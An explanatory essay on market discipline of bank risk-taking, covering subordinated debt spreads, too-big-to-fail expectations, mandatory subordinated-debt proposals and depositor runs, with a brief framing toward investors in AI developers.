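# Market discipline of bank risk-taking before and after 2008, and what it implies for investors in AI developers

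## What does it mean for investors to discipline a bank?

Market discipline is the restraint that a firm's funders put on its risk-taking. Lenders can charge a risky bank more, depositors can withdraw their money, and shareholders can press for new managers. Managers who foresee these responses may avoid the risk. Market discipline matters a great deal in banking because banks borrow far more, relative to their owners' investment, than most other firms do, and because governments protect many of their lenders. The long record of investors dealing with risky banks also makes banking a natural place to look for evidence on whether investors will restrain other firms whose failures would hurt outsiders, including developers of advanced AI.

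Early advocates of market discipline argued that if investors already police banks, the state need not pay officials to do the same work, and that regulation may even make investors less attentive. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Market Discipline* (2013), an essay on how banks monitor one another, holds that the financial crisis of 2007–09 and the scandals before it largely ended that reasoning. A more modest version survives, in which investors help supervisors rather than replace them.

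### Who loses first

A bank's balance sheet lists its assets, mostly loans, securities and cash, and the claims of the people who paid for them. If the bank fails, the law sets the order in which those people get their money back. In the United States, depositors come first. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government insurer, covers each depositor up to $250,000 and takes over the claims it pays. Senior creditors, such as holders of the bank's ordinary bonds, come next, followed by holders of subordinated debt. *The Feasibility and Desirability of Mandatory Subordinated Debt*, a 2000 report to Congress by the Federal Reserve Board and U.S. Treasury, explains that subordinated debt holders get nothing until the insurer has recovered its money in full. Shareholders own whatever remains, which is the bank's equity.

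A hypothetical bank has assets of 100, financed by 60 of insured deposits, 30 of senior uninsured funding, 5 of subordinated debt and 5 of equity. Its leverage (assets divided by equity) is 20. Its managers then take a gamble with an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 12.

| Funder | Claim before | After a gain of 10 | After a loss of 12 | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured depositors | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
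| Senior uninsured funders | 30 | 30 | 28 | −1 |
| Subordinated holders | 5 | 5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Shareholders | 5 | 15 | 0 | +2.5 |
| Whole bank | 100 | 110 | 88 | −1 |

The gamble loses 1 on average, but shareholders gain 2.5 on average because they keep the whole gain and can lose no more than their 5. When the gamble fails, which happens half the time, creditors bear the other 7 of the loss. Subordinated holders lose everything, and senior funders absorb the remaining 2. Insured depositors have no reason to care either way.

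The conflict comes from leverage. If the same bank had equity of 15 and senior funding of 20, shareholders would bear the full loss of 12 in the bad case. Their expected result would be a loss of 1, so they would turn the gamble down.

Creditors can also stop the gamble if they learn of the plan before they lend. Subordinated holders who expect to get nothing half the time would want 10 in the good case to break even on their 5, and senior funders would want 32. After paying both, shareholders would have 8 in the good case and nothing in the bad one, an average of 4 against the 5 they started with. Shareholders would then bear the whole expected loss, so they would have no reason to take the gamble. Advocates of market discipline have this mechanism in mind. It depends on timing, because creditors who have already lent for ten years at a fixed rate cannot reprice.

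Even when creditors price risk perfectly, a bank may still profit from taking a lot of it. If the gamble's gain were 16 instead of 10, it would earn 2 on average. Shareholders could then pay creditors the same compensation and still profit, although the bank would fail just as often. Bliss, in *Market discipline and subordinated debt*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, argues more generally that a manager will rationally choose a riskier portfolio if its return more than covers the higher cost of funds. Creditors charge for their own losses but not for the harm that a failure does to people outside the contract.

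Investors' preferences also shift as a bank weakens. Suppose assets have fallen to 90, so liquidation would leave nothing for shareholders or subordinated holders. The same gamble now gives subordinated holders an even chance of full repayment, while senior funders could lose 12. Bliss warns that subordinated holders in this position start to behave like shareholders and prefer more risk. Whether investors want a bank to limit its risk therefore depends on which claims they hold and how weak the bank is.

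### What lenders charge for risk

A lender's judgment of a bank shows up mainly in the credit spread, the yield on the bank's debt minus the yield on a safe bond of the same maturity. Leaving aside the premium that investors want for bearing risk, a rough approximation is:

spread ≈ probability of default × loss given default × (1 − probability of rescue)

The probability of default is the chance that the bank would fail within a year without state support. Loss given default is the share of the claim that the lender would not recover. Rescue means the state steps in and creditors lose nothing. With a 1% chance of default, a 60% loss and no chance of rescue, the spread is 0.6%, or 60 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). With a 50% chance of rescue, the spread is 30 basis points.

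The prospect of rescue also makes spreads respond less to new risk. If the chance of default doubles from 1% to 2%, the spread rises by 60 basis points when investors expect no rescue, by 30 when they think rescue is 50% likely, and by only 6 when they think it is 90% likely. The level of a spread therefore cannot distinguish a safer bank from one that investors expect to be rescued. A spread of 30 basis points is consistent with a 1% default risk and a 50% chance of rescue, or with a 0.5% default risk and no chance of rescue. Researchers learn more by measuring how much a spread changes when a separate measure of the bank's risk changes, which economists call the spread's risk sensitivity.

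Real spreads also depend on factors the formula leaves out. Bliss lists how easily a bond trades, options written into its terms, stale price quotes and conditions in the government bond market. A wider spread may mean a riskier bank, or just a bond that few people want to trade that month.

### Monitoring, influence and the supervisor's part

A high spread on a bank's debt restrains the bank only if someone acts on it. For that reason, Bliss and Flannery (2001), in *Market Discipline in the Governance of U.S. Bank Holding Companies*, divide market discipline into monitoring and influence. Monitoring means that investors accurately understand changes in a firm's condition and promptly build them into the prices of its securities. Influence means that a fall in those prices leads managers to counteract the problem behind it.

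The distinction between monitoring and influence affects how much of the evidence should be read. Bliss observes that most banking studies labeled "market discipline" test only monitoring, and when Bliss and Flannery looked for influence, they found little. Eighteen years later, *Market Discipline in Regulation* (Flannery and Bliss, 2019) still calls both parts necessary and neither sufficient.

Investors can force change at a firm that is already failing. Penn Central, an American railway company, filed for bankruptcy after lenders refused to renew its short-term debt. Angry shareholders can vote managers out or make a hostile takeover easier. Bank regulators usually hope for more routine discipline, in which a bank reduces its risks as its borrowing costs gradually rise. Lenders' refusal to fund a failing company is not evidence that this happens.

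Investors can discipline a bank directly or indirectly. In *Market Discipline as a Complement to Bank Supervision and Regulation*, Meyer (1999), then a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described direct discipline as the rise in a bank's cost of issuing debt when its risk rises. Managers who anticipate the higher cost have a reason to take less risk. Indirect discipline occurs when others watch the market prices of the bank's existing securities and act on them. Meyer included other lenders and trading partners in this group, but the term is most useful when limited to supervisors, because a lender that raises its rate after seeing the bank's bond price fall is still an investor raising the bank's borrowing cost, which is direct discipline.

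Indirect discipline in this narrower sense requires investors only to monitor the bank well, because the supervisor supplies the pressure. By 2000 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, were regularly ranking large banks by their debt spreads. According to the Federal Reserve Board and U.S. Treasury, a marked change could prompt a discussion between field staff and headquarters, and then closer monitoring of the bank. Meyer suggested going further and using market prices to time examinations, limit a bank's activities or raise its capital requirement. One difficulty is that a supervisor may fear the default itself, because of its effect on other banks, while a bondholder also cares how much money will be recovered afterwards.

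Reformers were most interested in subordinated debt. As the worked example shows, its holders take losses early and have no share in the gains, so their interests are close to the deposit insurer's, at least while the bank is sound. Meyer added that its long maturity makes its price more sensitive to risk and a quiet run by its holders less likely. Typical proposals would have required banks to keep outstanding subordinated debt equal to at least 2% of their risk-weighted assets (a total that counts riskier assets more heavily). In 2000, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury declined to recommend a requirement, because most large banking groups already issued the debt voluntarily and the extra benefit of requiring it looked too uncertain to justify the cost.

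### What discipline needs

Lane's *Market Discipline* (1993) names four requirements for market forces to prevent unsustainable borrowing of any kind: open capital markets, available information about the borrower's existing debts, no expectation of a bailout, and a borrower who responds to market signals. For companies, Bliss and Flannery add that monitoring the firm must be worth the investor's effort.

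1. Investors can see the risk. This is harder than for most firms, because banks exist to lend where information is scarce, and outsiders struggle to judge what the loans are worth.

2. Investors expect to bear the loss. Insured depositors do not, and other creditors will not if they count on a rescue. Meyer thought that even uninsured depositors might feel fairly safe, since the law ranks them ahead of other creditors.

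3. Investors can act on what they see, by repricing, withdrawing or voting while it still matters. Banks have ways around them. Meyer cited evidence that risky banks tend to replace risk-sensitive debt with insured deposits, and a firm that can pay for its investments from its own cash flow need not face the market at all.

4. Managers respond. They may have reasons of their own not to. A manager with a large bonus tied to the share price may side with shareholders against creditors, while one on a flat salary may be more cautious than shareholders would like.

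Market discipline fails if any one step fails. Even if investors price a bank's risk accurately, they won't change its behavior if managers ignore them. Managers who do respond to investors still learn nothing from creditors who expect the state to cover their losses.

### Why Basel II made market discipline its third pillar

In 1988 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of central banks and supervisors that sets international standards for banks, agreed its first capital accord, which dealt mainly with how much capital a bank must hold. Its *Consultative paper on a new capital adequacy framework* (1999) proposed adding two further "pillars", review by supervisors and market discipline, to the minimum requirement. Susan Krause, who chaired the committee's transparency group, said in a statement from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) that regulators "cannot supervise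 capital adequacy by the numbers alone".

Supervisors wanted investors' help partly because banks had grown larger, spread across more businesses and countries, and could change their positions faster than examiners could follow. In Meyer's view, investors have their own incentive to keep up with each innovation. Basel II also let some banks use their internal models to calculate how much capital they needed. *The New Basel Capital Accord* (2003), the Basel Committee's draft of the rules, gives this as a reason why disclosure had become especially relevant, since a bank with more discretion over its own capital requirement should have to show outsiders how it used that discretion.

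In practice the third pillar was a set of disclosure rules. The Basel Committee's *Working Paper on Pillar 3* (2001) argued that annual reports would often be too out of date for investors to act on, and proposed half-yearly disclosure of most figures, with quarterly capital ratios from large international banks. Under the proposal, a bank that failed to publish the key features of its internal rating system could not use that system to set its capital.

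Disclosure addresses the first of the four conditions but does little for the other three. A creditor who expects a rescue has little reason to read a bank's disclosures. Central bankers knew that market discipline had limits. *Market discipline and financial stability*, a 2001 speech from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee, called for more market discipline but warned that it would be imprudent to expect markets alone to deliver enough stability. The disclosure rules remained in place after the crisis, and BIS's *Pillar 3 framework* (2019) describes them as part of the committee's consolidated standards.

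### How governments changed what creditors could expect

Whether creditors expect to bear losses has depended less on disclosure than on what governments do when a large bank is failing. In the United States, the main changes came on five dates.

- May to July 1984: Continental Illinois, one of the largest US banks, suffers a run by its uninsured funders. The FDIC promises to protect all its depositors and general creditors, and then buys $1 billion of preferred stock in its parent company. Creditors of other big banks take note.

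- December 1991: Congress passes the FDIC Improvement Act (FDICIA). Supervisors must now step in early as a bank's capital falls, and the FDIC must normally choose the cheapest way to deal with a failure, which makes losses for uninsured creditors more likely. An exception remains for failures that threaten the wider system.

- September 2008: Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, files for bankruptcy and its creditors take heavy losses. Within weeks the US government is putting public money into other large financial firms to keep them standing.

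- July 2010: The Dodd-Frank Act gives the FDIC power to wind down a large financial firm at the expense of its shareholders and creditors, and requires the biggest firms to plan for their own failure.

- March 2023: Uninsured depositors run on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, and the authorities protect all deposits at both, including those above the insurance limit.

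## Did subordinated debt prices reflect bank risk before 2008?

If bondholders demand higher yields when they expect larger losses, spreads on bank debt should have responded less to risk after the government rescued Continental Illinois in 1984, and more once it began to let creditors lose money. Economists tested this mainly on subordinated debt, because its holders take losses early, share little of the upside, and lend for years at a time, so they cannot quickly withdraw their money. Holding companies, the parent firms that own banks, issued nearly all of the publicly traded subordinated debt in US banking. The government could therefore rescue a bank's depositors and still leave these bondholders with losses.

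### The standard test

A researcher gathers bonds from many banks, measures each one's spread over US Treasury bonds, and fits an equation of this kind:

spread = constant + γ₁ × overdue loans + γ₂ × leverage + … + bond features + error

Most of the risk measures come from published accounts. Common ones are loans at least 90 days overdue, loans on which the bank has stopped counting interest, property it has taken over from borrowers, and its liabilities relative to its equity. Including bond features, such as size, maturity and whether the bank may repay early, helps the researcher avoid attributing their effects to the bank's risk. A positive γ means investors charge more when that measure of risk is higher.

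Covitz, Hancock and Kwast (2004), in *A Reconsideration of the Risk Sensitivity of U.S. Banking Organization Subordinated Debt*, estimated how the spread on new bonds varied with leverage, measured as liabilities divided by roughly the market value of equity. For bonds issued between 1988 and 1992, the coefficient on leverage was 0.075, so the spread rose by about 7.5 basis points if the ratio rose from 10 to 11. This is evidence that investors monitored bank risk, but not that they influenced how much risk banks took.

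### From no link to a clear one

Avery, Belton and Goldberg (1988) ran the first well-known test, on 137 bonds from 71 holding companies in 1983 and 1984. According to the Federal Reserve Board and U.S. Treasury, they found that spreads were virtually unrelated to accounting measures of performance or to an index the FDIC had proposed for setting risk-based insurance premiums. Morgan and Stiroh (2005), summarizing the same work in *Too Big to Fail after All These Years*, note that even credit ratings were barely related to spreads.

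One possible explanation was that a straight-line equation is the wrong tool. A subordinated holder's payoff has a floor and a ceiling. Take a bank that owes 90 to depositors and senior creditors and 5 to subordinated holders, all due in a year. The subordinated holders get nothing if assets end the year below 90 and everything if assets end above 95. The standard option-pricing formula, with interest rates set to zero for simplicity, gives these values for their claim of 5:

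| Assets today | Asset volatility of 5% a year | Asset volatility of 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (solvent) | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 88 (insolvent) | 0.8 | 1.5 |

More volatility hurts debt holders when a bank is solvent but helps them when it is insolvent, so an insolvent bank's spread should fall as it takes more risk. If a sample mixes healthy and nearly failed banks, the two effects can cancel, and the estimated coefficient of spreads on risk can be near zero even if investors price every bond correctly.

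Gorton and Santomero (1990) dealt with this by using an option model to infer, from the yields on the same 137 bonds, the asset volatility that investors expected. They then tested whether accounting measures of risk were correlated with that volatility, and they too reported little support for market discipline. However, *Market Discipline and the Valuation of Bank Subordinated Debt*, another version of their work, reports in its abstract that accounting measures did predict the implied volatility. Hassan (1993) also found a link when he adapted their model to bonds from 1984 to 1988 that the issuer could not repay early. The finding that investors ignored risk in the early 1980s is therefore less certain than later summaries suggest. It is based largely on one set of bonds from two years, and Continental was rescued in the middle of that period.

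In *Evidence of Bank Market Discipline in Subordinated Debenture Yields* (1996), Flannery and Sorescu followed 422 bonds from 80 holding companies and three banks over a longer period, 1983 to 1991. Risk measures were correlated with yields over the whole period, most clearly in the last three years. Covitz and colleagues report that the 1985–88 data alone showed no significant link. Flannery and Sorescu conclude that investors "rationally reflected changes in the government's policy" on absorbing private losses.

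The policy had changed. In 1984 the FDIC put money into Continental's parent company, which protected the parent's bondholders. By the late 1980s it more often arranged for another bank to buy a failed bank's assets and take on its deposits, and gave the parent nothing. When the Bank of New England failed in 1991, its parent's bondholders were not fully repaid.

The timing alone does not prove that weaker expectations of rescue caused the change. The end of the 1980s was also a turbulent time for US banks, and a link between risk and spreads is easier to detect when banks differ more in financial health. *Testing for Market Discipline in the European Banking Industry* (Sironi 2001) provides further evidence from subordinated bonds that European banks issued between 1991 and early 2000. It measures risk with ratings of each bank's own strength, which exclude any outside support. Spreads were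 sensitive to these ratings, and became more so over the decade. Sironi attributes the trend to monetary union, which made rescues look harder to afford by taking monetary policy away from national central banks and limiting government budgets.

The one exception he found was banks that governments owned or guaranteed, whose spreads did not respond to risk. Comparing them with banks that lacked state backing is more persuasive than the trend, because both groups were in the same market in the same years.

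By the 1990s, most American studies were also finding a link between subordinated debt prices and bank risk. Jagtiani and Lemieux (2000) studied five failed banks whose parent companies had traded bonds, and found that subordinated spreads began to rise steeply about five quarters before failure. The sample is very small, and because it includes only failures, it cannot show how often spreads rose at banks that survived. Still, holders of these bonds clearly did not expect a rescue.

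### The 11 banks named too big to fail

Some banks' creditors may still feel safe even if creditors on average do not. In September 1984 the Comptroller of the Currency conceded to Congress that the government might support other large banks as it had supported Continental. The *Wall Street Journal* then published a list of 11 such banks. Morgan and Stiroh used the list to test whether the news changed how investors priced those banks' bonds.

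They compared 162 new bonds from the nine quarters before the announcement and the nine quarters after it, using credit ratings as the measure of risk. This creates a complication, because the agencies build expected government support into their ratings. In fact, the ratings of the named banks improved by about one notch relative to those of other banks. Morgan and Stiroh handle the problem with a simple model, in which

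slope for a bank that might be rescued = slope for other banks × (1 − investors' probability of rescue) ÷ (1 − raters' probability of rescue)

The slope is the number of extra basis points investors charge for each notch lower in rating. If investors and raters think a rescue equally likely, the two slopes are the same. The slope for the named banks is flatter only if investors think a rescue more likely than the raters do.

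| Extra spread for a rating one notch worse | Named banks | Other banks |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1984 to 1986 | 15.4 basis points | 39.7 basis points |
| 1993 to 1998 | 8 basis points | 19.2 basis points |

Before the Comptroller of the Currency named 11 banks as too big to fail in 1984, a one-notch lower credit rating added about 14.5 basis points to a bank's bond spread, with no significant difference between those 11 banks and the others. Afterwards, investors demanded a much larger increase in spread for a lower rating from banks that were not on the list. For the 1990s, Morgan and Stiroh studied 584 bonds and traced the 11 banks through later mergers. They found that the gap between the two groups remained even after the 1991 law that was supposed to close it.

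In both periods, the named banks' slope was about two-fifths of the other banks' slope. Under the model, the data fit equally well if raters saw a 50% chance of rescue and investors saw an 80% chance, or if raters saw no chance and investors saw a 60% chance.

The result for the 1990s is more robust than the one for 1984. It holds under several definitions of a big bank that use size instead of the newspaper's list, and it weakens but remains significant when bonds rated below investment grade are excluded. The 1984 result weakens considerably without those bonds, which Morgan and Stiroh attribute to the small sample. In earlier work on about 600 bonds from 1993 to 1998, Morgan and Stiroh found that investors on average priced bank risk about as sharply as the risk of other companies, but less sharply for banks that were large or hard to understand. Acharya, Anginer and Warburton (2015),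 in *End of Market Discipline*, report a similar difference by size in bonds traded from 1990 to 2012.

These findings are compatible with Flannery and Sorescu's. Investors could learn after 1989 that they might lose money on most bank bonds while still believing that the government would protect a few very large banks, the ones whose failure would do the most damage.

### The bonds that banks did not issue

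A bank can choose when to sell bonds, and it may wait if investors demand too high a spread. All these tests therefore lack data on the spreads that banks refused to pay.

Suppose three safe banks would pay spreads of 60, 80 and 100 basis points, and three risky ones 120, 160 and 200. The averages differ by 80. If no bank will issue above 150, only one risky bank sells a bond, at 120, so the difference in the data is 40 and investors appear half as sensitive to risk as they are.

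Covitz and colleagues corrected for this using data on the 50 largest US holding companies in each quarter. They first estimated the probability that a company would issue subordinated debt, based on its risk, size, tax position and supervisory rating, and on the state of the bond market. They then added a term calculated from that probability to the spread equation, to account for unobserved reasons for issuing that might also affect the spread. The supervisory rating is useful for this because it is known to managers but not to investors.

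The table shows how the correction changed the results. The test statistic is used to judge whether five risk measures jointly matter, and a value above 11.1 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The average effect is how many percentage points the five measures together added to a company's spread.

| Period | New bonds | Test statistic, uncorrected | Test statistic, corrected | Average effect, uncorrected | Average effect, corrected |
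|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–87 | 31 | 10.4 | 27.4 | −0.02 | 0.69 |
| 1988–92 | 120 | 90.8 | 80.4 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| 1993–2002 | 232 | 15.8 | 40.2 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

With the correction, investors appear to have priced bank risk even in the mid-1980s, when they had the most reason to expect rescues. That would fit earlier findings that interest rates on large certificates of deposit already varied with bank risk.

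But the evidence for those years is weak. Of the 31 bonds, 24 date from 1987, and the equation has about half as many coefficients as there are bonds. Three of the five risk measures have the wrong sign. More foreclosed property, for instance, goes with a lower spread. When Covitz and colleagues combined the five measures into one index, its coefficient was positive but far from statistically significant. The selection problem is real, but this sample is too small to show that investors were responding to bank risk before 1988. For the later periods, the correction changes little, and spreads are strongly linked to risk with or without it.

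In their figures, risk sensitivity surprisingly fell after 1992, even though the tougher closure rules were in force. Some of the drop in the average effect could mean that banks had fewer bad loans, but the coefficient on the combined index also fell, to about a quarter of its earlier value. *Market Discipline in Banking Reconsidered* (2004), a companion paper by the same economists, suggests that investors expected earlier closures to leave them with smaller losses. Under the new rules, a bank whose tangible equity fell below 2% of its assets would normally go into receivership within 90 days, before it could lose much more.

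Halving the loss given default makes subordinated debt prices less sensitive to bank risk by exactly as much as a 50% chance of rescue does, which makes all such price evidence harder to interpret. If prices became less sensitive over time, the reason may be better supervision rather than a greater expectation of rescue. This is less of a problem for Morgan and Stiroh's study, because it compares big banks with smaller ones under the same law.

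The companion paper also finds that from 1988 on, riskier companies were less likely to sell subordinated debt, while in 1985–87 the published risk measures made no significant difference to whether a company issued. Covitz and colleagues count this deterrence as a form of discipline because a company that borrows less has lower leverage, other things being equal. They concede that the discipline may be weak, since banks could raise money elsewhere.

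### Why one bank's spread is hard to read

Many researchers avoid the gap in new issues by using the prices at which investors trade existing bonds, but these prices have a different bias. Bonds trade less as they age, because long-term investors hold on to them, and buyers want extra yield, called a liquidity premium, on a bond that they may struggle to sell. This premium can be large even where default is not a concern. In 1987, US Treasury notes close to maturity yielded 0.43 percentage points more than comparable Treasury bills, although the same government backed both.

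In an earlier version of the companion paper, Covitz and colleagues note that the age of a bank's bonds depends on its risk. A risky bank that stops issuing has only old bonds in the market. Its spread then widens partly because those bonds are hard to trade, and a researcher may attribute the whole increase to investors' alertness. This overstates discipline, the opposite of the bias in new issues. After accounting for managers' issuing decisions, that version concluded that discipline was about equally strong before and after the 1991 law. The 2004 papers, which used slightly different periods and methods, found that risk sensitivity fell. The estimated effect of the law evidently depends a good deal on the specification.

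Liquidity can also disappear across the whole market at once. After Russia defaulted in August 1998, trading in bank bonds dried up along with trading in other corporate debt. A supervisor who watched only spreads could have mistaken this for a sudden loss of confidence in particular banks.

Bliss tested whether a bond's spread could be used to infer its credit rating. Ratings were a statistically significant predictor of spreads, but spreads predicted ratings poorly. A relationship that is clear across hundreds of bonds can still be too loose for a supervisor to use it to identify a troubled bank.

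The reversal near insolvency seems to have mattered less in the data than in theory. According to Morgan and Stiroh, allowing for it did not change the conclusions of either Gorton and Santomero or Flannery and Sorescu. It would matter more to a supervisor watching a single bank close to failure, whose spread might narrow because its managers had begun to gamble.

### What examiners knew before bondholders

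Bond prices can reflect a bank's risks only if investors know about them. Government examiners visit US banks every 12 to 18 months, read individual loan files and give each bank a confidential rating from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). In *The Informational Advantage of Specialized Monitors*, DeYoung, Flannery and colleagues (1998) asked whether these visits produced information that bond prices did not already reflect.

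The study first predicted each bank's examiner rating from its published accounts, using 3,992 observations of 1,079 national banks from 1986 to 1995. It used the difference between the actual and predicted ratings as a measure of the examiner's private information. It then tested whether this information was related to changes in the subordinated debt spreads of 61 holding companies between 1989 and 1995.

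A one-standard-deviation increase in bad news from bank examinations was associated with a rise of about 28 basis points in the spread on a banking company's subordinated debt during the same quarter, or 13% of the average company's spread. Bad news from an examination in the previous four months also helped to predict changes in spreads up to nine months ahead. Good news made no difference, probably because managers had already announced it.

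Bondholders of most banks had reason to pay attention in these years, so the lag reflects a lack of information more than a lack of interest. It weakens the case for using spreads in place of examinations, but spreads can still help supervisors because they can be updated at any time, while an examiner's knowledge goes out of date. DeYoung and colleagues cite work by Cole and Gunther, who found that examination ratings more than six months old were worse than ordinary financial ratios at predicting banks' financial distress.

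The 1998 paper found almost no sign that investors accepted narrower spreads because they expected supervisors to fix a bank's problems, but the published version, *The Information Content of Bank Exam Ratings and Subordinated Debt Prices* (2001), reports that the market priced in likely regulatory action. If so, spreads partly reflect what investors expect supervisors to do, and a supervisor who relies on them is partly relying on predictions of supervisors' own actions.

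### Plans to make banks issue

If risky banks stop issuing subordinated debt when their spreads would be most informative, one remedy is to require them to keep issuing it. The first proposals for mandatory subordinated debt, in the 1980s, were meant simply to have private investors absorb more of the losses before the deposit insurer did. As evidence grew that spreads followed risk, reformers proposed using the debt as a trigger to force supervisors to act.

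Charles Calomiris, an economist at Columbia University, designed the most automatic version of a subordinated debt requirement. He wrote it for developing countries but expected an American plan to work similarly. A bank would have to keep two-year subordinated debt equal to about 2% of its risky assets, with one twenty-fourth of it falling due each month. The interest rate on the debt could not exceed the Treasury bill rate by more than a set margin, perhaps 3 percentage points. Large banks would have to sell the debt to foreign financial institutions.

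For a bank with $240 billion of risky assets, the requirement would be $4.8 billion, of which $200 million would mature each month. If no one would buy the replacement debt below the cap, the bank would have to shrink its assets by one twenty-fourth, or about $10 billion, over the following month. A bank that could never issue again would wind down completely in a little over two years, without any decision by a supervisor.

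In 2000, Douglas Evanoff and Larry Wall, economists in the Federal Reserve System, proposed phasing in a subordinated debt requirement. Congress would first bar the FDIC from ever covering subordinated holders' losses. The 25 largest banks would then have to hold ten-year subordinated debt worth at least 2% of their risk-weighted assets and issue some every year. If a bank's debt traded at junk-bond yields for two weeks, supervisors would presume it was severely short of capital. If it failed to issue, they would presume it was critically short, the category that normally leads to closure. Later, the requirement would rise to 3%, and banks would have to issue at least twice a year.

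From 1998, Argentina required its banks to issue subordinated debt each year worth 2% of their deposits. A bank could comply by borrowing privately from another bank, and a later amendment let it hold extra capital and liquid assets instead. Calomiris and Andrew Powell found that safer banks were more likely to comply by issuing the debt, which suggests that investors were charging risky banks enough to deter them from issuing. But the debt hardly traded, and the central bank did not reveal how each bank had complied, so outsiders learned little from the scheme.

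In the United States, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 ordered the Federal Reserve and the Treasury to study a requirement that banking companies issue subordinated debt, and to report within 18 months. They accepted much of the reformers' case. They wrote that subordinated debt imposed the most discipline in times of stress, when riskier companies were less likely to issue it, and that a mandate could keep those companies in the market. But they advised waiting, because supervisors could already get signals from share prices, the closure rules of 1991 had not been through a recession, and a revision of the Basel rules was under way. They also worried about the cost of forcing a company to borrow in a bad market, especially if the bank itself had to issue the debt rather than its parent.

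There was little public pressure to go further. The Treasury's request for comments drew two replies, both from large bank holding companies that opposed a mandate. One asked that any mandate excuse banks from issuing subordinated debt during market disruptions such as the Asian financial crisis, an exemption that would have removed much of the mandate's purpose.

The fiercest objection came from the Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee, a group of independent, mostly academic experts that included Calomiris. In *Requiring Large Banks To Issue Subordinated Debt* (2001), it argued that the two agencies were asking for evidence that only a mandate could produce, because nobody would learn what investors would charge troubled banks as long as those banks could stay out of the market. The committee wanted a trial of the mandate at the very largest banks, with no automatic penalties at first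 and the option to abandon it if it brought no benefit.

The committee was right about the missing data, but its trial would have required more than banks were already doing. It wanted banks, not their parents, to issue debt worth at least 2% of their assets. Parents had issued nearly all the traded debt, and the two agencies reported only that virtually all the largest groups had more than 1% of their assets outstanding. Congress never imposed the requirement. If it had, regular issues would have reduced both the selection problem and the bias from aging bonds, but investors who expected a rescue could have kept buying the largest banks' debt at narrow spreads. To prevent this, Evanoff and Wall's plan and the committee's earlier proposal both ruled out government protection for subordinated holders, though investors would have found that promise hardest to believe for the banks on the 1984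 list.

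## Do uninsured depositors restrain risky banks or only flee failing ones?

Uninsured depositors, whose balances exceed the insurance limit, can usually withdraw their money the same day. This gives them more power over a bank than bondholders have, but it makes the bank safer only if managers feel the threat early. If depositors ignore the bank's risks until it is close to insolvency and then all leave at once, the threat doesn't restrain managers, and the run may bring down sound banks too.

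### Two theories of bank runs

Charles Calomiris and Charles Kahn argued in 1991 that banks offer withdrawable deposits because the threat of withdrawal keeps bankers honest. In their model, a banker who learns that the loans are going bad may be tempted to make off with what is left. Depositors can find out too, but only with some effort. The effort is worthwhile because the bank pays people in the order they arrive, so those who were watching get all their money back while the rest may lose some. A run forces the bank to liquidate before the banker can loot it.

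In 1983 Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig had drawn a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same first-come, first-served rule. In their model, a bank is in danger even if nobody misbehaves, because its loans take time to pay off and lose value in a hurried sale.

Suppose 100 people each deposit $1, and each can have $1 back today or $1.02 in a year. The bank makes 100 loans of $1. A loan repays $1.20 in a year but sells for only 80 cents today. If 20 people need cash now, the bank sells 25 loans to pay them and can keep its promise to everyone else. If 60 people withdraw, it must sell 75 loans, and the remaining 25 will bring in only $30 for the 40 people who waited.

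| Withdrawals today, out of 100 | Paid to each person who waits, if loans repay $1.20 | Paid to each person who waits, if loans repay $1.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $1.02 | $1.02 |
| 40 | $1.00 | $0.92 |
| 60 | $0.75 | $0.69 |
| 80 | $0 | $0 |

If the loans repay $1.20, waiting becomes a mistake once more than 40 people withdraw. A depositor who expects that many withdrawals should withdraw too, even though the bank could have paid everyone if they had stayed calm. The run is a failure of coordination, and nobody can learn anything about the banker from it.

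The two theories lead to opposite views of deposit insurance. In Diamond and Dybvig's theory, insurance stops runs with almost no drawback, because depositors who are sure of getting their money back have no reason to rush to withdraw it. Calomiris and Kahn's theory implies that insurance also removes depositors' reason to monitor the banker.

A real run can have both causes. In the right-hand column, where the loans are worse but the bank is still solvent, waiting becomes a mistake after only about 27 withdrawals. Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner (2005) formalized this idea in a model where weak banks are more prone to panics. So even if runs mostly hit weak banks, panic may still have played a part. That pattern also would not show that the fear of a run had made any banker more careful beforehand.

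### Evidence from before 2023

Much of the early evidence comes from large certificates of deposit, which pay a fixed rate for a fixed term, often a few months. In the 1980s the US insurance limit was $100,000, so most of the money in the largest certificates was uninsured. Timothy Hannan and Gerald Hanweck (1988) compared rates across banks and found that those with more variable earnings and lower capital ratios paid more. David Ellis and Mark Flannery (1992) tracked the certificate rates of large money-center banks over time, using each bank's share price to measure changes in its risk, and concluded that the rates included a premium for default. Depositors therefore seem to have priced risk at some very large banks in the 1980s, the decade of the Continental Illinois rescue. The evidence from subordinated bonds in that period is mixed.

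Maria Soledad Martinez Peria and Sergio Schmukler (2001) studied Argentina, Chile and Mexico in the 1980s and 1990s. Depositors withdrew money from riskier banks and demanded higher rates from them. Deposit insurance did not seem to weaken either response, perhaps because depositors doubted that the insurer would pay promptly, or at all. During crises, deposits and rates also moved for reasons unrelated to the condition of individual banks. After the crises, depositors were more attentive to bank risk than they had been before.

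These studies show that depositors monitor banks on average, while account records show which depositors do so. Rajkamal Iyer and Manju Puri (2012) used records from an Indian cooperative bank that suffered a run in 2001 after a larger bank nearby failed. Depositors with uninsured balances, balances just under the insurance limit, or weak ties to the bank were more likely to run. In a later study with Nicholas Ryan, they compared two runs on a single bank, the first when its solvency was in little doubt and the second when it was in serious doubt. Staff and borrowers, who presumably knew the bank best, were less likely than others to join the first run and more likely to join the second.

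Informed depositors behaved similarly in Germany in 1931. Kristian Blickle, Markus Brunnermeier and Stephan Luck found that banks with deposits at other banks were better than other depositors at identifying which banks would eventually fail.

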